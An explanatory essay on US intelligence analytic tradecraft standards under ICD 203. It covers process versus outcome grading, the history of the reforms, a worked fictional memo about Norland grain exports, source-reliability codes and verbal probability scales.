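# Analytic Tradecraft Standards: Grading Intelligence and Policy Analysis by Its Process

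## Why analysis is judged by how it was done

Intelligence analysts turn what a government has learned about foreign powers, armed groups and distant events into written judgments for policymakers. Analytic tradecraft standards require them to describe their sources, explain their uncertainty, consider other explanations and argue logically. In the United States, these standards are part of Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), issued in 2007 by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the country's intelligence agencies. Reviewers grade finished reports against the directive, looking mainly at how the analyst reasoned and presented the case, and much less at whether the judgments proved correct.

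The psychologists Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, identify policymakers in the executive branch and Congress as the core consumers of intelligence analysis. They observe that these officials want guidance most when they suspect the world is about to surprise them. According to an interview in Statecraft's *How to be a good intelligence analyst*, the president's list of main concerns and a community-wide ranking of threats together steer collection and analysis. An analytic product, or report, is a finished written assessment. It can be a short item in the President's Daily Brief or a National Intelligence Estimate, a long paper that sets out the agencies' joint view. ODNI says in *Objectivity* that the agencies do not recommend policy.

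Suppose an analyst writes in January that a foreign government has an 80% chance of surviving the year, and it falls in October. Outcome-based evaluation counts the forecast as a miss because the government fell. Process-based evaluation examines what the analyst knew in January, how good the sources were, whether the report covered the ways the government might fall, and whether 80% was reasonable given that evidence. The agencies lean toward judging the process, though most people's first instinct is to check the outcome. Some of the agencies' reasons are statistical, and others are specific to the work of warning governments.

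### The trouble with outcomes

First, outcomes depend partly on luck. An 80% chance that the government survives leaves a one-in-five chance that it falls, so its fall in October does not show that the analyst was wrong. Only a series of judgments can show that, and there are two standard ways to score a series.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If an analyst gives ten events a 70% chance each and seven of them happen, the analyst is well calibrated at 70%. Calibrated forecasts can still be uninformative. If half the events in question happen, someone who answers "50%" every time is perfectly calibrated but doesn't tell the reader which events are more likely.

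The Brier score reflects this. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), averaged over all the forecasts. Lower scores are better. An 80% judgment that comes true scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, and one that fails scores (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. If four of five such judgments come true, the average is (4 × 0.04 + 0.64) / 5 = 0.16. The person who always answers 50% gets 0.25 whatever happens.

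Now take two analysts who both say "80%" a great deal. One analyst's judgments come true 80% of the time and the other's 65% of the time. The difference matters: over the long run the overconfident analyst scores 0.65 × 0.04 + 0.35 × 0.64 = 0.25, no better than answering 50% to everything. How many judgments does it take to tell the two apart? Assume a supervisor who accepts a 5% risk of wrongly accusing a calibrated analyst (a one-sided 5% test) and wants an 80% chance of catching the overconfident one (80% power). The usual normal approximation gives

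$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{0.80 \times 0.20} + 0.842\sqrt{0.65 \times 0.35}}{0.80 - 0.65}\right)^2 \approx 50$$

where 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on the normal curve that correspond to the 5% and the 80%. In practice the supervisor would become suspicious if 35 or fewer of the 50 came true. Exact binomial figures for that rule are close to the target: it would wrongly flag the calibrated analyst about 6% of the time and catch the other about 81% of the time. A smaller fault takes far longer to find. Telling 80% from 75% needs about 420 judgments.

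All 50 judgments must be resolved, meaning everyone agrees on what happened, and roughly independent of one another. An analyst who covers one country may write a dozen judgments that all depend on the same leader staying in power, and those provide much less information than a dozen independent ones. If an analyst produces ten 80% judgments a year that meet both conditions, the supervisor has to wait five years for enough of them, and one or both people may have changed jobs by then.

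Some judgments never resolve cleanly. In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, Tetlock and Mellers (2011) collect common objections to scoring analysts on accuracy, including the problem of forecasts that miss only on the deadline. A specialist in 1988 might have thought that the Soviet Union would break up within ten years but not within five. It had broken up by the end of 1991. A grader could mark the specialist wrong on the timing, or give credit for being much closer to the truth than almost anyone else in the field.

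Other objections concern what governments do with a forecast. A good warning can prevent the event it predicts, and then looks like a false alarm. In the extreme case of the September 11 attacks, Tetlock and Mellers point out that the attacks would not have occurred if somebody in an agency had held usable information about the plot. People still argue over whether the Y2K computer bug was a threat that preparation averted or never much of a threat. A forecast can also come true because officials act on it, even if it was unsound. Officials who treat a neutral population as insurgents, for example, may turn it into one. And when an analyst predicts the effects of one policy but the government adopts another, the prediction is never tested.

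Luck and most outside shocks average out over a long enough record, but the effect of successful warnings does not. When a warning prompts action that prevents the event, the warning looks like a false alarm, so the error is always in the same direction. An office will keep accumulating these apparent false alarms as long as its warnings work.

Knowing how an event turned out also biases the people who judge an analysis. They exaggerate how well they foresaw the event and have trouble recalling the probabilities they gave it beforehand, which psychologists call hindsight bias. They also show outcome bias, the tendency to rate a decision by its result even when they can see how carefully somebody made it. Tetlock and Mellers argue that together these biases make agencies far more likely to be blamed for a miss than praised for careful reasoning.

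Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology, can describe what this does to an agency over time. It separates how well a person can tell two things apart from how readily the person raises an alarm. Suppose two equally skilled analysts are sorting authoritarian regimes into stable and unstable ones. The evidence on many regimes is ambiguous, and pressure on the analysts cannot make it clearer. One analyst warns on thin evidence, catching most collapses but raising many false alarms. The other waits for strong evidence, raising few false alarms but missing more collapses. After an attack that nobody predicted, critics push an agency to lower its threshold for warning. After a threat that turned out not to exist, they push it to raise the threshold again. Tetlock and Mellers call this "accountability ping-pong", which moves the threshold but leaves skill unchanged. They admit that nobody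 knew how accurate the agencies were or how much they could improve.

### Answering for the process or for the result

Psychologists who study accountability distinguish pure process accountability, where analysts answer only for how they reached a conclusion, from pure outcome accountability, where they answer only for whether it was right. Real organisations mix the two, but intelligence agencies have leaned heavily towards process. The National Research Council's *Intelligence Analysis* (2011), a volume of behavioural science written for the agencies, notes that analysts often answer more for following procedures than for accuracy, on the assumption that the procedures will produce accurate analysis.

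The case for judging analysis by its process starts with fairness. Punishing analysts for events outside their control demoralises them and changes what they write. Some adopt the consensus view, since a manager can hardly dismiss everyone. Others, having committed themselves in public, insist they were right about everything except the date. People can also game outcome measures. Tetlock and Mellers cite managers at the food company H. J. Heinz, whose bonuses depended on earnings rising every year. To produce smooth growth, they shifted shipment dates and paid for services before receiving them, at a cost to the company. An intelligence office could similarly improve its record by forecasting a lot of easy things or reclassifying its errors as "almost right". Individual analysts competing on accuracy might keep information from one another.

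Defenders of outcome accountability reply that a rough measure with known faults is better than none. They worry that process rules become ritual, and that analysts work at looking rigorous to superiors instead of understanding the world. Reviewers may also share the analyst's assumptions, or a senior figure may have intimidated them. A process review doesn't help a dissenter when the colleagues running it dismiss the dissenter as careless, whereas a record of having been right offers some protection. Rules also cover only the methods that somebody thought to write down, while an analyst who answers for results is free to find better ones. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* supports this view, having found in a ten-month forecasting tournament that answering for outcomes improved accuracy more than answering for process.

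Much of the disagreement is about which people fear more, process reviews becoming empty procedure or forecast scores being padded. Tetlock and Mellers decline to say whether the American system has struck the right balance. The strongest objections to judging analysis by outcomes apply to single dramatic cases, which are the ones public inquiries judge that way. Those objections apply less to a long record of scored forecasts, which agencies could keep alongside process reviews, at least for questions that eventually get a clear answer.

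### From Sherman Kent to ICD 203

The idea that analysts should meet common standards is older than the directive. Sherman Kent, a Yale historian who ran the CIA's Office of National Estimates in the 1950s and 1960s, pressed colleagues to be clear about how likely they thought things were. For decades, however, such standards were passed on through training courses and office habits, and no rule required all the agencies to follow them.

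Two failures changed that. The agencies did not foresee the attacks of September 11, 2001, and critics said they had failed to piece together the information they had. Then, in October 2002, a National Intelligence Estimate judged that Iraq was continuing its programmes for weapons of mass destruction, but nobody could find the weapons after the 2003 invasion. Critics said the agencies had inferred too much from their information. The commission that investigated September 11 recommended, among other things, a new official to manage the whole intelligence effort, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Director of National Intelligence and Intelligence Analysis* recounts.

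In December 2004 the U.S. Congress passed the *Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004*, which created the post of Director of National Intelligence. Three of its sections are the legal foundation for grading analysis:

- Section 1017 requires the Director to make somebody responsible for ensuring that agencies conduct alternative analysis, or "red-team analysis", of the information and conclusions in their reports, where appropriate.
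- Section 1019 requires the Director to name a person or office to ensure that finished reports are timely, objective, independent of political considerations, based on all available sources and sound in tradecraft. That person or office must regularly review reports in detail and may not take part in producing any of them. Each review should cover sources, uncertainty, the line between evidence and assumption, and alternative analyses.
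- Section 1020 requires a named individual within ODNI to whom its analysts can bring complaints about politicisation, bias or poor tradecraft, and who can counsel, arbitrate and open inquiries.

Thomas Fingar, the first deputy director for analysis, was responsible for putting this into practice. In *From Mandate to Results*, Fingar (2024) recalls that the act set goals but did not say how to reach them. He recruited Nancy Bernkopf Tucker, a diplomatic historian from Georgetown University, to build the office that would set standards and evaluate reports, partly to signal that outsiders were involved. The act also called for an annual report to Congress on the results. Fingar's team pooled the findings for all the agencies and showed each agency only its own strengths and weaknesses, so that nobody could publish a ranking of the agencies.

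ICD 203 was issued on 21 June 2007 with eight tradecraft standards. One was accuracy, which the directive acknowledged reviewers could assess only in retrospect, and only if the necessary information became available. The current version, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), replaced it on 2 January 2015 and added a ninth standard, the effective use of visual information. It also requires every agency to run its own evaluation programme, with the standards as the core criteria.

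Two technical amendments have followed. One made the ODNI Analytic Ombuds, the official who hears analysts' complaints, an independent post reporting directly to the deputy director for mission integration. It implements a memorandum signed on 22 August 2022, so it was made after that date. The other requires annual training in the standards for all analysts, and most likely dates from June 2023, when the Director reapproved the standards. That date fits the legal deadline for setting up such training. According to the U.S. Code's *Assignment of responsibilities relating to analytic integrity*, an act of 23 December 2022 gave agencies 180 days to do so, or until 21 June 2023.

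Congress changed the surrounding law again in December 2025. The training must now be a stand-alone course that covers how to report bias or politicisation, and the office responsible for analytic integrity must survey intelligence staff every year about the objectivity of analysis. The same law ended the Director's duty to brief Congress each year on the product reviews, but the Director must still report on complaints and must now list the reports that drew them. The directive remains in force, and ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives*, the official list, still included it in April 2026.

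### Whether the analysts were to blame

Many scholars think this reform addressed the wrong problem. They build on the work of the political scientist Richard Betts, who argued in 1978 that in the best-known intelligence failures, collectors seldom made the worst mistakes and analysts only occasionally did. Most were made by decision-makers, whose policies had already narrowed what they could see and who were sometimes too busy to read the reports. Betts thought better analytic procedures could improve intelligence slightly, but that expecting more from them was a dangerous illusion.

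Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman (2018), in *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, trace how later writers applied this to the events behind ICD 203. John Gentry sorts a state's failures to protect itself from surprise into six categories and holds that neither of the two concerning analysis explains September 11. Amy Zegart studied the intelligence reforms that official panels had proposed before the attacks. Of the recommendations, 28% called for closer cooperation across the agencies and the rest of government, and politics had blocked many of the proposals. The official who was supposed to coordinate the agencies controlled only 15% of the intelligence budget.

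Mark Phythian's evidence on Iraq includes an exchange about "Curve Ball", the informant behind the claim that Iraq had mobile biological weapons plants. The only American intelligence official who had met him doubted him and told the CIA. The deputy chief of the CIA's Iraqi task force replied that "this war's going to happen regardless of what Curve Ball said or didn't say". This is very strong evidence that the decision to go to war didn't depend on the intelligence. But the deputy chief also conceded that, in the interest of truth, the agency owed somebody a sentence or two of warning about the source. A reviewer applying ICD 203 would look for that warning, so the episode is an analytic failure as well as a political one, even if giving the warning would have changed nothing.

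Fingar, who carried out the reform, accepts much of the critics' account of its history. Fingar writes that the act rested in part on a narrative that blamed bad intelligence for policy errors, and that it unfairly disparaged all analysts for the sins of a few. Most of the standards repackaged what good analysts already did. Some critics therefore also complain that the directive added paperwork to common sense. Others object that analysis is meant to provide insight, which no checklist can capture. Fingar answers that before the reform nobody could assume that analysts in different agencies worked to the same standard, and that common training and evaluation made it easier for agencies to trust and use each other's reports.

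Even Gentry, one of the sternest critics, grants that analysts have plenty of room for error, as Marcoci and colleagues note. If Betts is right about where the worst mistakes happen, outcomes are an even poorer test of analysis. A sound report that a president ignores can lead to the same disaster as a bad report that a president follows, so anyone who wants to know which one an agency produced has to read the report.

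## What the nine standards require of a report

The five overarching standards of ICD 203 are the qualities listed in the 2004 act: objectivity, timeliness, independence from political considerations, use of all available sources and sound tradecraft. The directive spells out the last in nine analytic tradecraft standards. A reviewer can rarely tell from reading a report whether it reached its readers in time or whether anyone pressured the analyst, but most of what the nine standards cover is visible in the text.

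The standards describe what finished analysis should look like and leave the method to the analyst. Neil Wiley, then chairman of the National Intelligence Council, made this point at an ODNI-sponsored conference in February 2020, according to CENTRA Technology's *Government-Private Sector Analytic Tradecraft Standards* (2020). The directive also allows for differences in purpose, sources, deadline and readership, so a crisis note need not look like a long estimate.

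Take a fictional case. A policymaker wants to know whether Norland, a grain exporter, will restrict its exports within six months. The analyst has three pieces of evidence: an official says that the agriculture ministry has drafted an export ban, the harvest is 18% below average, and the state trading firm has just signed new export contracts. A hurried analyst might write:

> Reporting indicates that Norland is preparing to ban grain exports. With the harvest failing, the government has no choice but to protect supplies at home. A ban could have serious consequences for importing countries, and we continue to monitor the situation closely.

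This reads smoothly and may even turn out to be right, but it falls short of nearly every standard on the list.

### Describing the sources

The sourcing standard requires the writer to identify the sources behind a judgment and describe whatever affects their quality. The phrase "reporting indicates" does neither, so a policymaker might assume that a judgment rests on many cabinet papers when it rests on one official's account.

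ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* (ICD 206), a companion directive, sets out how to cite sources. The analyst adds a numbered endnote wherever the text cites a source directly or a judgment depends on one, and the endnote points to the most original usable source. This helps expose cases where three newspaper stories all go back to the same person.

When a source's quality affects a judgment, the analyst must also include a source descriptor, preferably in the main text. The descriptor briefly explains what makes the source better or worse, such as its access, motives or expertise, the age of its information, or the chance of deception. In the Norland case, the reader needs to know whether the official saw the draft or only heard about it, and whether the official wants a ban. Analysts take descriptors of intelligence and diplomatic sources from the original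 documents, and must flag and explain any substantial change.

A source summary statement does the same for the evidence as a whole, covering its strengths and weaknesses, which sources matter most to the key judgments, and where sources support or contradict each other. ODNI strongly encourages these statements but does not require them. For Norland, one sentence would be enough to say that the case for a ban depends on one official and that the new contracts are evidence against it.

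Agencies remove the sourcing from any version intended for public release, so outsiders cannot fairly grade published intelligence reports on this standard. In a crisis, an agency can send out a report without full sourcing but must reissue it with the sourcing within 30 days.

Pangea Research's *Sourcing for OSINT ICD 206 01* points out that neither directive explains how to cite a social media post or document the use of an AI tool. A supplement on publicly and commercially available information, which ODNI revised in 2024, now covers both. In GovCIO Media & Research's *IC Adopts New Standards for Open-Source Intelligence*, Jason Barrett, the official in charge of open-source intelligence, called the supplement the first of several necessary updates.

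### The letter-and-number code

Raw military reports often reach the analyst with a grade already attached. Samet (1975), in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, gives the labels that the US Army and NATO used:

| Reliability of the source | Accuracy of the information |
|---|---|
| A: completely reliable | 1: confirmed by other sources |
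| B: usually reliable | 2: probably true |
| C: fairly reliable | 3: possibly true |
| D: not usually reliable | 4: doubtfully true |
| E: unreliable | 5: improbable |
| F: reliability cannot be judged | 6: truth cannot be judged |

The rater should choose the letter and the number independently. A good source can pass on an absurd rumour (B5), and a habitual liar can report something that others confirm (E1). In practice, raters rarely use such combinations. Samet describes an earlier Army field exercise in which 87% of ratings fell on the diagonal from A1 to F6, and 74% were B2. Good sources may send mostly true reports, or raters may choose one grade and match the other to it. In either case, the number gave readers very little information beyond the letter.

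Samet then tested how readers interpreted the code. Thirty-seven Army captains near the end of an intelligence course estimated the probability that a report with each combination of grades was true. Their estimates averaged 81% for B2 and 60% for C3, and a drop of one number lowered the estimate about as much as a drop of two letters. The captains largely agreed on how to rank the combinations but not on what the grades meant. When they saw only the words "fairly reliable", their estimates ranged from 40% to 80%. Samet suggested replacing the code with a single number for the likelihood that a report is true.

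The code, which dates from the 1940s, is still widely used. Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) tested it on 74 Canadian and British analysts and 175 members of the public. Both groups gave higher ratings when either grade was better. Unlike Samet's captains, they mostly gave the two grades similar weight when judging whether information was accurate, although the analysts rated E1 as more accurate than A5. When judging how trustworthy the information was, they usually gave more weight to the source's grade. The weight readers give each grade therefore depends partly on what they are asked to judge.

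Even when a source's grade is clear, an analyst must still decide how much weight to give a poor source. Johnson (1974), in *The Effect of Data Source Reliability on Intuitive Inference*, told 22 newly trained Army image interpreters exactly how reliable each source was and asked them for the odds between two hypotheses. They were generally too cautious, but became overconfident with the least reliable sources. They seemed to work out what a report would mean if it were true, then scale that down by the source's reliability.

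Some made-up numbers show why this goes wrong. Suppose an event has a 90% chance of happening under one hypothesis and a 10% chance under the other, and a source reports correctly 60% of the time, whether or not the event happens. If the source reports the event, the odds in favour of the first hypothesis change by a factor of

$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.1}{0.6 \times 0.1 + 0.4 \times 0.9} = \frac{0.58}{0.42} \approx 1.4$$

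The shortcut gives 0.6 × 9 = 5.4. This makes a report that should barely change the analyst's estimate look like strong evidence, because the shortcut leaves out the chance that the source reported an event that never happened.

A descriptor in words, such as "has seen the draft but favours a ban", at least gives a policymaker the reason for doubt, which a grade such as "C3" does not. None of these experiments tested whether readers weigh such descriptions more consistently than grades.

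### Separating information, assumption and judgment

The next standard, on uncertainty, requires a report to state how likely its main judgments are and how confident the analyst is in their basis. The phrase "is preparing to ban" omits both.

The next standard requires the writer to distinguish between information, assumptions and judgments. ODNI defines assumptions as suppositions that frame or support an argument, and judgments as conclusions drawn from the underlying information, analysis and assumptions. For example, "the harvest is 18% below average" is information, "the government cares more about food prices at home than about export earnings" is an assumption, and "Norland will restrict exports" is a judgment.

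The hurried paragraph does not distinguish between the three. The official said that the ministry had drafted a ban, and the analyst turned this into "preparing to ban", a claim about what the government intends. Ministries draft many measures they never use. "No choice" is worse because it presents the assumption as a fact.

Analysts must state an assumption only when the argument depends on it or when it fills an important gap in the information, and they must then explain how the judgment would change if the assumption were false. A reviewer can test whether an argument depends on an assumption by supposing the opposite. For example, if Norland's government needs foreign currency more than it fears expensive bread, a poor harvest is much weaker evidence of a coming ban.

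The standard on alternatives requires a report to identify and assess other plausible explanations or outcomes. The hurried paragraph omits them all, including the possibility that the ministry drafted the ban only as a precaution.

These requirements overlap. The directive calls for indicators (future signs that would change the analyst's view) under the standards on uncertainty, assumptions and alternatives, so leaving them out can count against a report three times. In *The ODNI Rating Scale Issues Abound*, van Gelder (2019) asks whether the standards are adequately delineated, and they are not in their treatment of indicators.

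### Relevance and logic

To meet the relevance standard, a report must address the issues its readers face and explain the implications. The phrase "serious consequences for importing countries" could appear in a memo about any exporter. A more useful statement would name the countries that depend on Norland's grain and explain how soon a shortage would affect them.

The logic standard requires a report to state its main message first. If the report contains several judgments, the message must follow from all of them together. Evidence and reasoning must support each judgment, and the wording must be unambiguous. The report must also be consistent with itself and acknowledge significant contrary evidence.

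The hurried paragraph's most serious fault is that it leaves out the new export contracts, the only evidence against its conclusion. A policymaker who hears about them elsewhere will wonder what else the analyst left out.

It also contains a gap that a reviewer could find without knowing anything about Norland. If the country normally grows 100 units of grain, eats 60 and exports 40, an 18% fall leaves it with 82, enough to meet domestic demand and still export 22. The shortfall may well raise prices and alarm the government, but it does not establish that there is "no choice". To support that claim, the analyst would need figures for consumption and reserves.

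Analogies need the same scrutiny. Handy, who recently ran a tradecraft evaluation programme at the Department of Homeland Security, writes in *Analogical Reasoning in Intelligence Analysis* that analysts often reason by analogy and that choosing a sound one is difficult. An export ban that Norland imposed after a bad harvest ten years ago is a useful analogy only if the country's reserves, prices and politics are similar now.

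### Explaining a change of view

A report must also state whether its main judgments match the agency's earlier published analysis, differ from it, or are the agency's first on the subject. If the judgments have changed, the report must make clear what new information or different reasoning led to the change. A daily report need only mention changes.

Suppose the policymaker read before the harvest that Norland was unlikely to restrict exports, and now reads that it is likely to. Norland may have changed course, the analyst may have reinterpreted old evidence, or a new analyst may have taken over the account. Each calls for a different response, and the policymaker can't tell which happened unless the report explains why the judgment changed. An unchanged judgment can mislead too. Three reports in a row that predict a ban look like growing evidence, even if all three rely on the same conversation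 with the same official.

A report fails the consistency standard if it doesn't say how its judgments compare with earlier reporting, or if it does so only with a stock sentence, since ODNI specifically warns against boilerplate. The standard also requires agencies to bring significant disagreements between them to the reader's attention. Jorhena Thomas of Georgetown University argued at the 2020 conference that this requirement deserved its own standard. CENTRA Technology reports that bank analysts who adapted the nine standards for their industry dropped the consistency standard as unnecessary. It probably matters more to officials who follow one country for years than to a bank deciding whether a particular transaction is suspicious.

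### Why accuracy is an odd item on the list

"Makes accurate judgments" does not seem to belong here, since reviewers can assess it only in retrospect.

The detailed wording partly solves this, because most of it concerns effort and willingness to commit. Analysts must make the most accurate judgments the available information allows, and must not avoid difficult ones to reduce the risk of being wrong. They must also be precise about the likelihood, timing and nature of an event, so that somebody can check the judgment later. "A ban could have serious consequences" fails because no outcome could prove it wrong.

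In practice, the accuracy standard is mainly a rule against vagueness. A reviewer who takes its title literally has to wait for events to show whether a judgment was right, while one who follows its detailed wording checks much of what the uncertainty and logic standards already cover. ODNI also treats conveying the analyst's intended message to readers as part of accuracy, and a completely wrong forecast can meet that requirement.

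The last standard concerns visual information. According to CENTRA Technology, it originated in 2014, as President Obama began receiving intelligence briefings on an iPad. Analysts should use a map, chart or table where it conveys something better than prose, and its content must also meet the other standards. A chart of Norland's harvests whose vertical axis starts at 80% of the average would make a poor year look like a collapse.

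### The memo corrected

The analyst also has details on file about the official, along with an earlier memo on the same question. A corrected version might read:

> Norland is likely to restrict grain exports within the next six months, by a quota or tax if not by an outright ban. We have moderate confidence in this judgment because the direct evidence comes from one agriculture ministry official. The official has seen a draft ban and has reported accurately before, but favours restrictions and does not know the cabinet's view. Ministry figures put the harvest 18% below average. We assume that the government will put food prices at home ahead of export earnings; if it does not, restrictions are unlikely. The state trading firm has just signed new export contracts, which is evidence against our judgment, and the ministry may have drafted the ban only as a precaution. Cancelled contracts would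 make restrictions more likely, and further large sales would make them less likely. Before the harvest we judged restrictions unlikely, but the crop figures and the draft changed our view. Countries that buy most of their grain from Norland would have to find other suppliers at short notice.

| What changed | Standard |
|---|---|
| The official's access, record and leanings replace "reporting indicates" | Sources |
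| "Likely" gives the odds, and a separate sentence gives confidence and the reason for it | Uncertainty |
| A draft is only a draft, and the government's priorities appear as an assumption | Information, assumption and judgment |
| The draft may be a precaution, and the reader learns which signs to watch for | Alternatives |
| The memo identifies which countries would suffer and how | Relevance |
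| The judgment comes first, the contracts appear, and "no choice" is gone | Logic |
| The memo admits a reversal and explains it | Change of view |
| A deadline and a definition of "restrict" make the judgment checkable | Accuracy |
| There is still no chart, because one harvest figure does not need one | Visual information |

The new version is roughly four times as long. In a short item for a busy reader, the analyst would move some of the detail to the endnotes. The standards also don't determine whether "likely" is right, since another analyst could give more weight to the contracts, call the chances roughly even and meet every standard just as well.

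### Other countries' versions

Britain created the post of Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA) after the 2004 Butler Report on the intelligence behind the invasion of Iraq. The post is part of the Joint Intelligence Organisation, and its holder heads a profession of more than 1,700 analysts. The current standards, which PHIA (2025) published in March 2025, require analysis to be independent, clear, comprehensive, auditable, relevant, rigorous, objective and timely.

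Most of the content of the British standards would be familiar to an American analyst, but they have no separate headings for accuracy or visual information. Instead, British analysts must make judgments falsifiable by stating a hypothesis, a verbal probability and a timeframe. This keeps the most useful part of the American accuracy standard without its misleading title. They must also keep a fully referenced copy of each report for auditors, including significant evidence against its judgments.

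Australia's Office of National Intelligence has adopted much of the American framework in its own wording, and CENTRA Technology describes the office's approach as often less prescriptive. The office also holds a biannual Key Judgments Review, in which each branch examines whether its judgments still hold after a year and how it met the core standards, then defends its answers to a senior manager and the tradecraft team. The review therefore considers outcomes as well as process, but it is slow, takes time away from new work, and may lead analysts to think that only the key judgments matter. A participant at the 2020 conference reported that managers in Canada had spent five years training to evaluate how well their analytical methods worked.

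### Is this just common sense?

Critics who dismiss the standards as common sense or old practice are right that they are old. George H. W. Bush, as head of the CIA, issued analytic standards in 1976 that became the foundation for those in ICD 203. *ICs Struggle to Express*, an article published by the CIA, recounts that even before then, officials who read intelligence, especially at the Pentagon, were complaining about how agencies expressed uncertainty. A National Security Council committee planned several sessions on the problem in 1974 and 1975.

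Defenders can cite the same history, because everyone knew the advice but the government had no programme for rating reports against it until 2006. That fits Fingar's argument that nobody could assume common standards across agencies. Samet's captains also show how little shared common sense can achieve, since they were all taking the same course and still disagreed widely about what "fairly reliable" meant.

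Jim Marchio of the National Intelligence University raised a more serious worry at the 2020 conference, that the standards have become a box-checking exercise and may even hinder critical thinking. ODNI bans boilerplate in explaining a change of view, but no similar rule stops an analyst from adding a token alternative that nobody in the office believes.

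## Stating how likely an event is and how sure the analyst is

The corrected Norland memo calls export restrictions "likely" and expresses "moderate confidence" in a separate sentence. Both follow the uncertainty standard in ICD 203, which gives each probability word a numerical range and treats confidence separately. Britain has a similar scale, the Probability Yardstick. According to the UK government, Defence Intelligence developed the original in the early 2000s, and British analysts now use an updated version.

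| ICD 203, first set | ICD 203, second set | Range | UK term | UK range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| almost no chance | remote | 1–5% | remote chance | above 0 to about 5% |
| very unlikely | highly improbable | 5–20% | highly unlikely | about 10–20% |
| unlikely | improbable | 20–45% | unlikely | about 25–35% |
| roughly even chance | roughly even odds | 45–55% | realistic possibility | about 40% to just under 50% |
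| likely | probable | 55–80% | likely or probable | about 55–75% |
| very likely | highly probable | 80–95% | highly likely | about 80–90% |
| almost certain | nearly certain | 95–99% | almost certain | about 95% to just under 100% |

ODNI strongly encourages American analysts to use only one set of terms. A report that mixes sets must include a disclaimer that the paired terms mean the same thing, because a reader who sees "unlikely" on one page and "improbable" on the next may look for a difference in meaning.

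The American and British scales differ most just below 50%. An American analyst who puts the chance of a coup at 42% writes "unlikely", while a British analyst writes "realistic possibility", which sounds much more like a warning. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) leaves gaps between the British ranges. These matter little if analysts round to the nearest 5%, except that an even chance still has no term. NATO has a third scale, on which "likely" means 60–90%.

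The British guidance also warns against phrases such as "Y might happen", which hint at a judgment without stating one. Kucharski's *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* describes a large public quiz in which people split almost evenly over whether "could happen" or "might happen" was more probable.

Even with fixed ranges, probability words are hard to combine when an argument has several steps. Suppose Norland will restrict exports only if the spring rains fail and the agriculture minister wins a party vote, and the analyst judges these events independent and each "likely". The chance of both is somewhere between 0.55 × 0.55 = 30% and 0.80 × 0.80 = 64%, which runs from "unlikely" to "likely". The midpoints give 0.675 × 0.675 = 46%, a roughly even chance. If the two events are equally probable, each needs a probability of at least 74% for both together to be "likely". Mandel,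 Dhami and colleagues (2021), in *Arithmetic computation with probability words and numbers*, point out that experts often have to combine verbal estimates, although people aren't taught to do arithmetic with words.

### Likelihood and confidence

Confidence describes how well founded an estimate of an event's likelihood is, which depends on the sources, the reasoning and the analyst's grasp of the subject. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the difference between confidence and likelihood with a fair coin, which most people would say with high confidence has a 50% chance of landing heads.

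The best estimate for a bent coin that nobody has tossed before is also 50%, but confidence is low. If each coin then lands heads eight times in ten tosses, the estimate for the fair coin stays at 50%. The estimate for the bent coin rises to (8 + 1) / (10 + 2) = 75%, assuming every degree of bias seemed equally plausible at the start. This difference is useful to a policymaker who has two reports that both give a "roughly even chance". If confidence is low because information is missing, it may be worth waiting for more, since the estimate could change a lot.

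ICD 203 forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. In "we assess with moderate confidence that Norland is likely to restrict exports", a reader could easily take "moderate" as weakening "likely". A National Intelligence University paper (2024), written around 2019, traces the rule to complaints from senior readers. In 2013 Robert Cardillo, then a deputy director at ODNI, told writers for the President's Daily Brief and the National Intelligence Council to separate the two statements, and the 2015 directive extended the rule to all analysts.

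The paper reports that the confusion continued. The 2007 directive had asked for confidence levels without defining them, so agencies chose their own criteria, and "moderate" seems to have become the default. Likelihood and confidence are also not fully independent, because the same evidence supports both. Low confidence makes sense for likelihoods in the middle of the scale but very little sense at the ends. For example, the paper treats it as nonsense to report with low confidence that one country will "almost certainly" invade another tomorrow, since an analyst with such a poor basis for the judgment should not be almost certain.

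Some reports state how confident analysts are in a judgment but not how likely they think it is to be true. Friedman and colleagues cite the January 2017 assessment of Russian interference in the US presidential election, which printed a scale of probability words but used none of them in its key judgments. The CIA and FBI had high confidence that Vladimir Putin had tried to help Donald Trump win, and the National Security Agency had moderate confidence. Readers could see that the agencies differed in confidence, but not how likely any of them thought it was that Putin had tried to help Trump.

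British analysts also rate confidence as high, moderate or low, using a standard tool that covers the information base, the rigour of the analysis, and how complex and volatile the subject is. They then state where the remaining uncertainty comes from and, where appropriate, what would reduce it. That statement is probably more useful than the rating, since a minister can't tell from "moderate" alone whether to wait for another source.

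### What readers think the words mean

In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance that Cuban exiles could overthrow Fidel Castro at about 30%, but in their written advice to President Kennedy they gave the plan "a fair chance of success". The officer who wrote the advice thought readers would understand this as "not too good", but Kennedy took it as favourable, as Friedman and colleagues recount. The Bay of Pigs invasion went ahead and failed. A published scale ought to prevent such misunderstandings if readers know it or look it up.

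The psychologist David Budescu tested this with the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science. The panel uses "very likely" for probabilities above 90%, but most people in a study covering 24 countries and 17 languages took it to mean around 70%, according to Fordham University, where Budescu works. Printing numbers beside the words doubled the share of correct readings for the most extreme terms. The panel's scale may have added to the confusion because its ranges overlap. "Likely" means anything above 66%, which includes the whole "very likely" range.

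ICD 203's ranges do not overlap in this way, and readers do better with them. In *Verbal probabilities* (2019), Wintle, Fraser and colleagues showed 924 members of the public, about half of them Australian, eight sentences from US intelligence reports. One group saw the sentences without ranges. A second could click on a link to the table of ranges, a third could hover over the probability word to see its range, and a fourth saw the range in brackets after the word. For each sentence, participants gave their lowest, best and highest estimates of the probability the writers meant.

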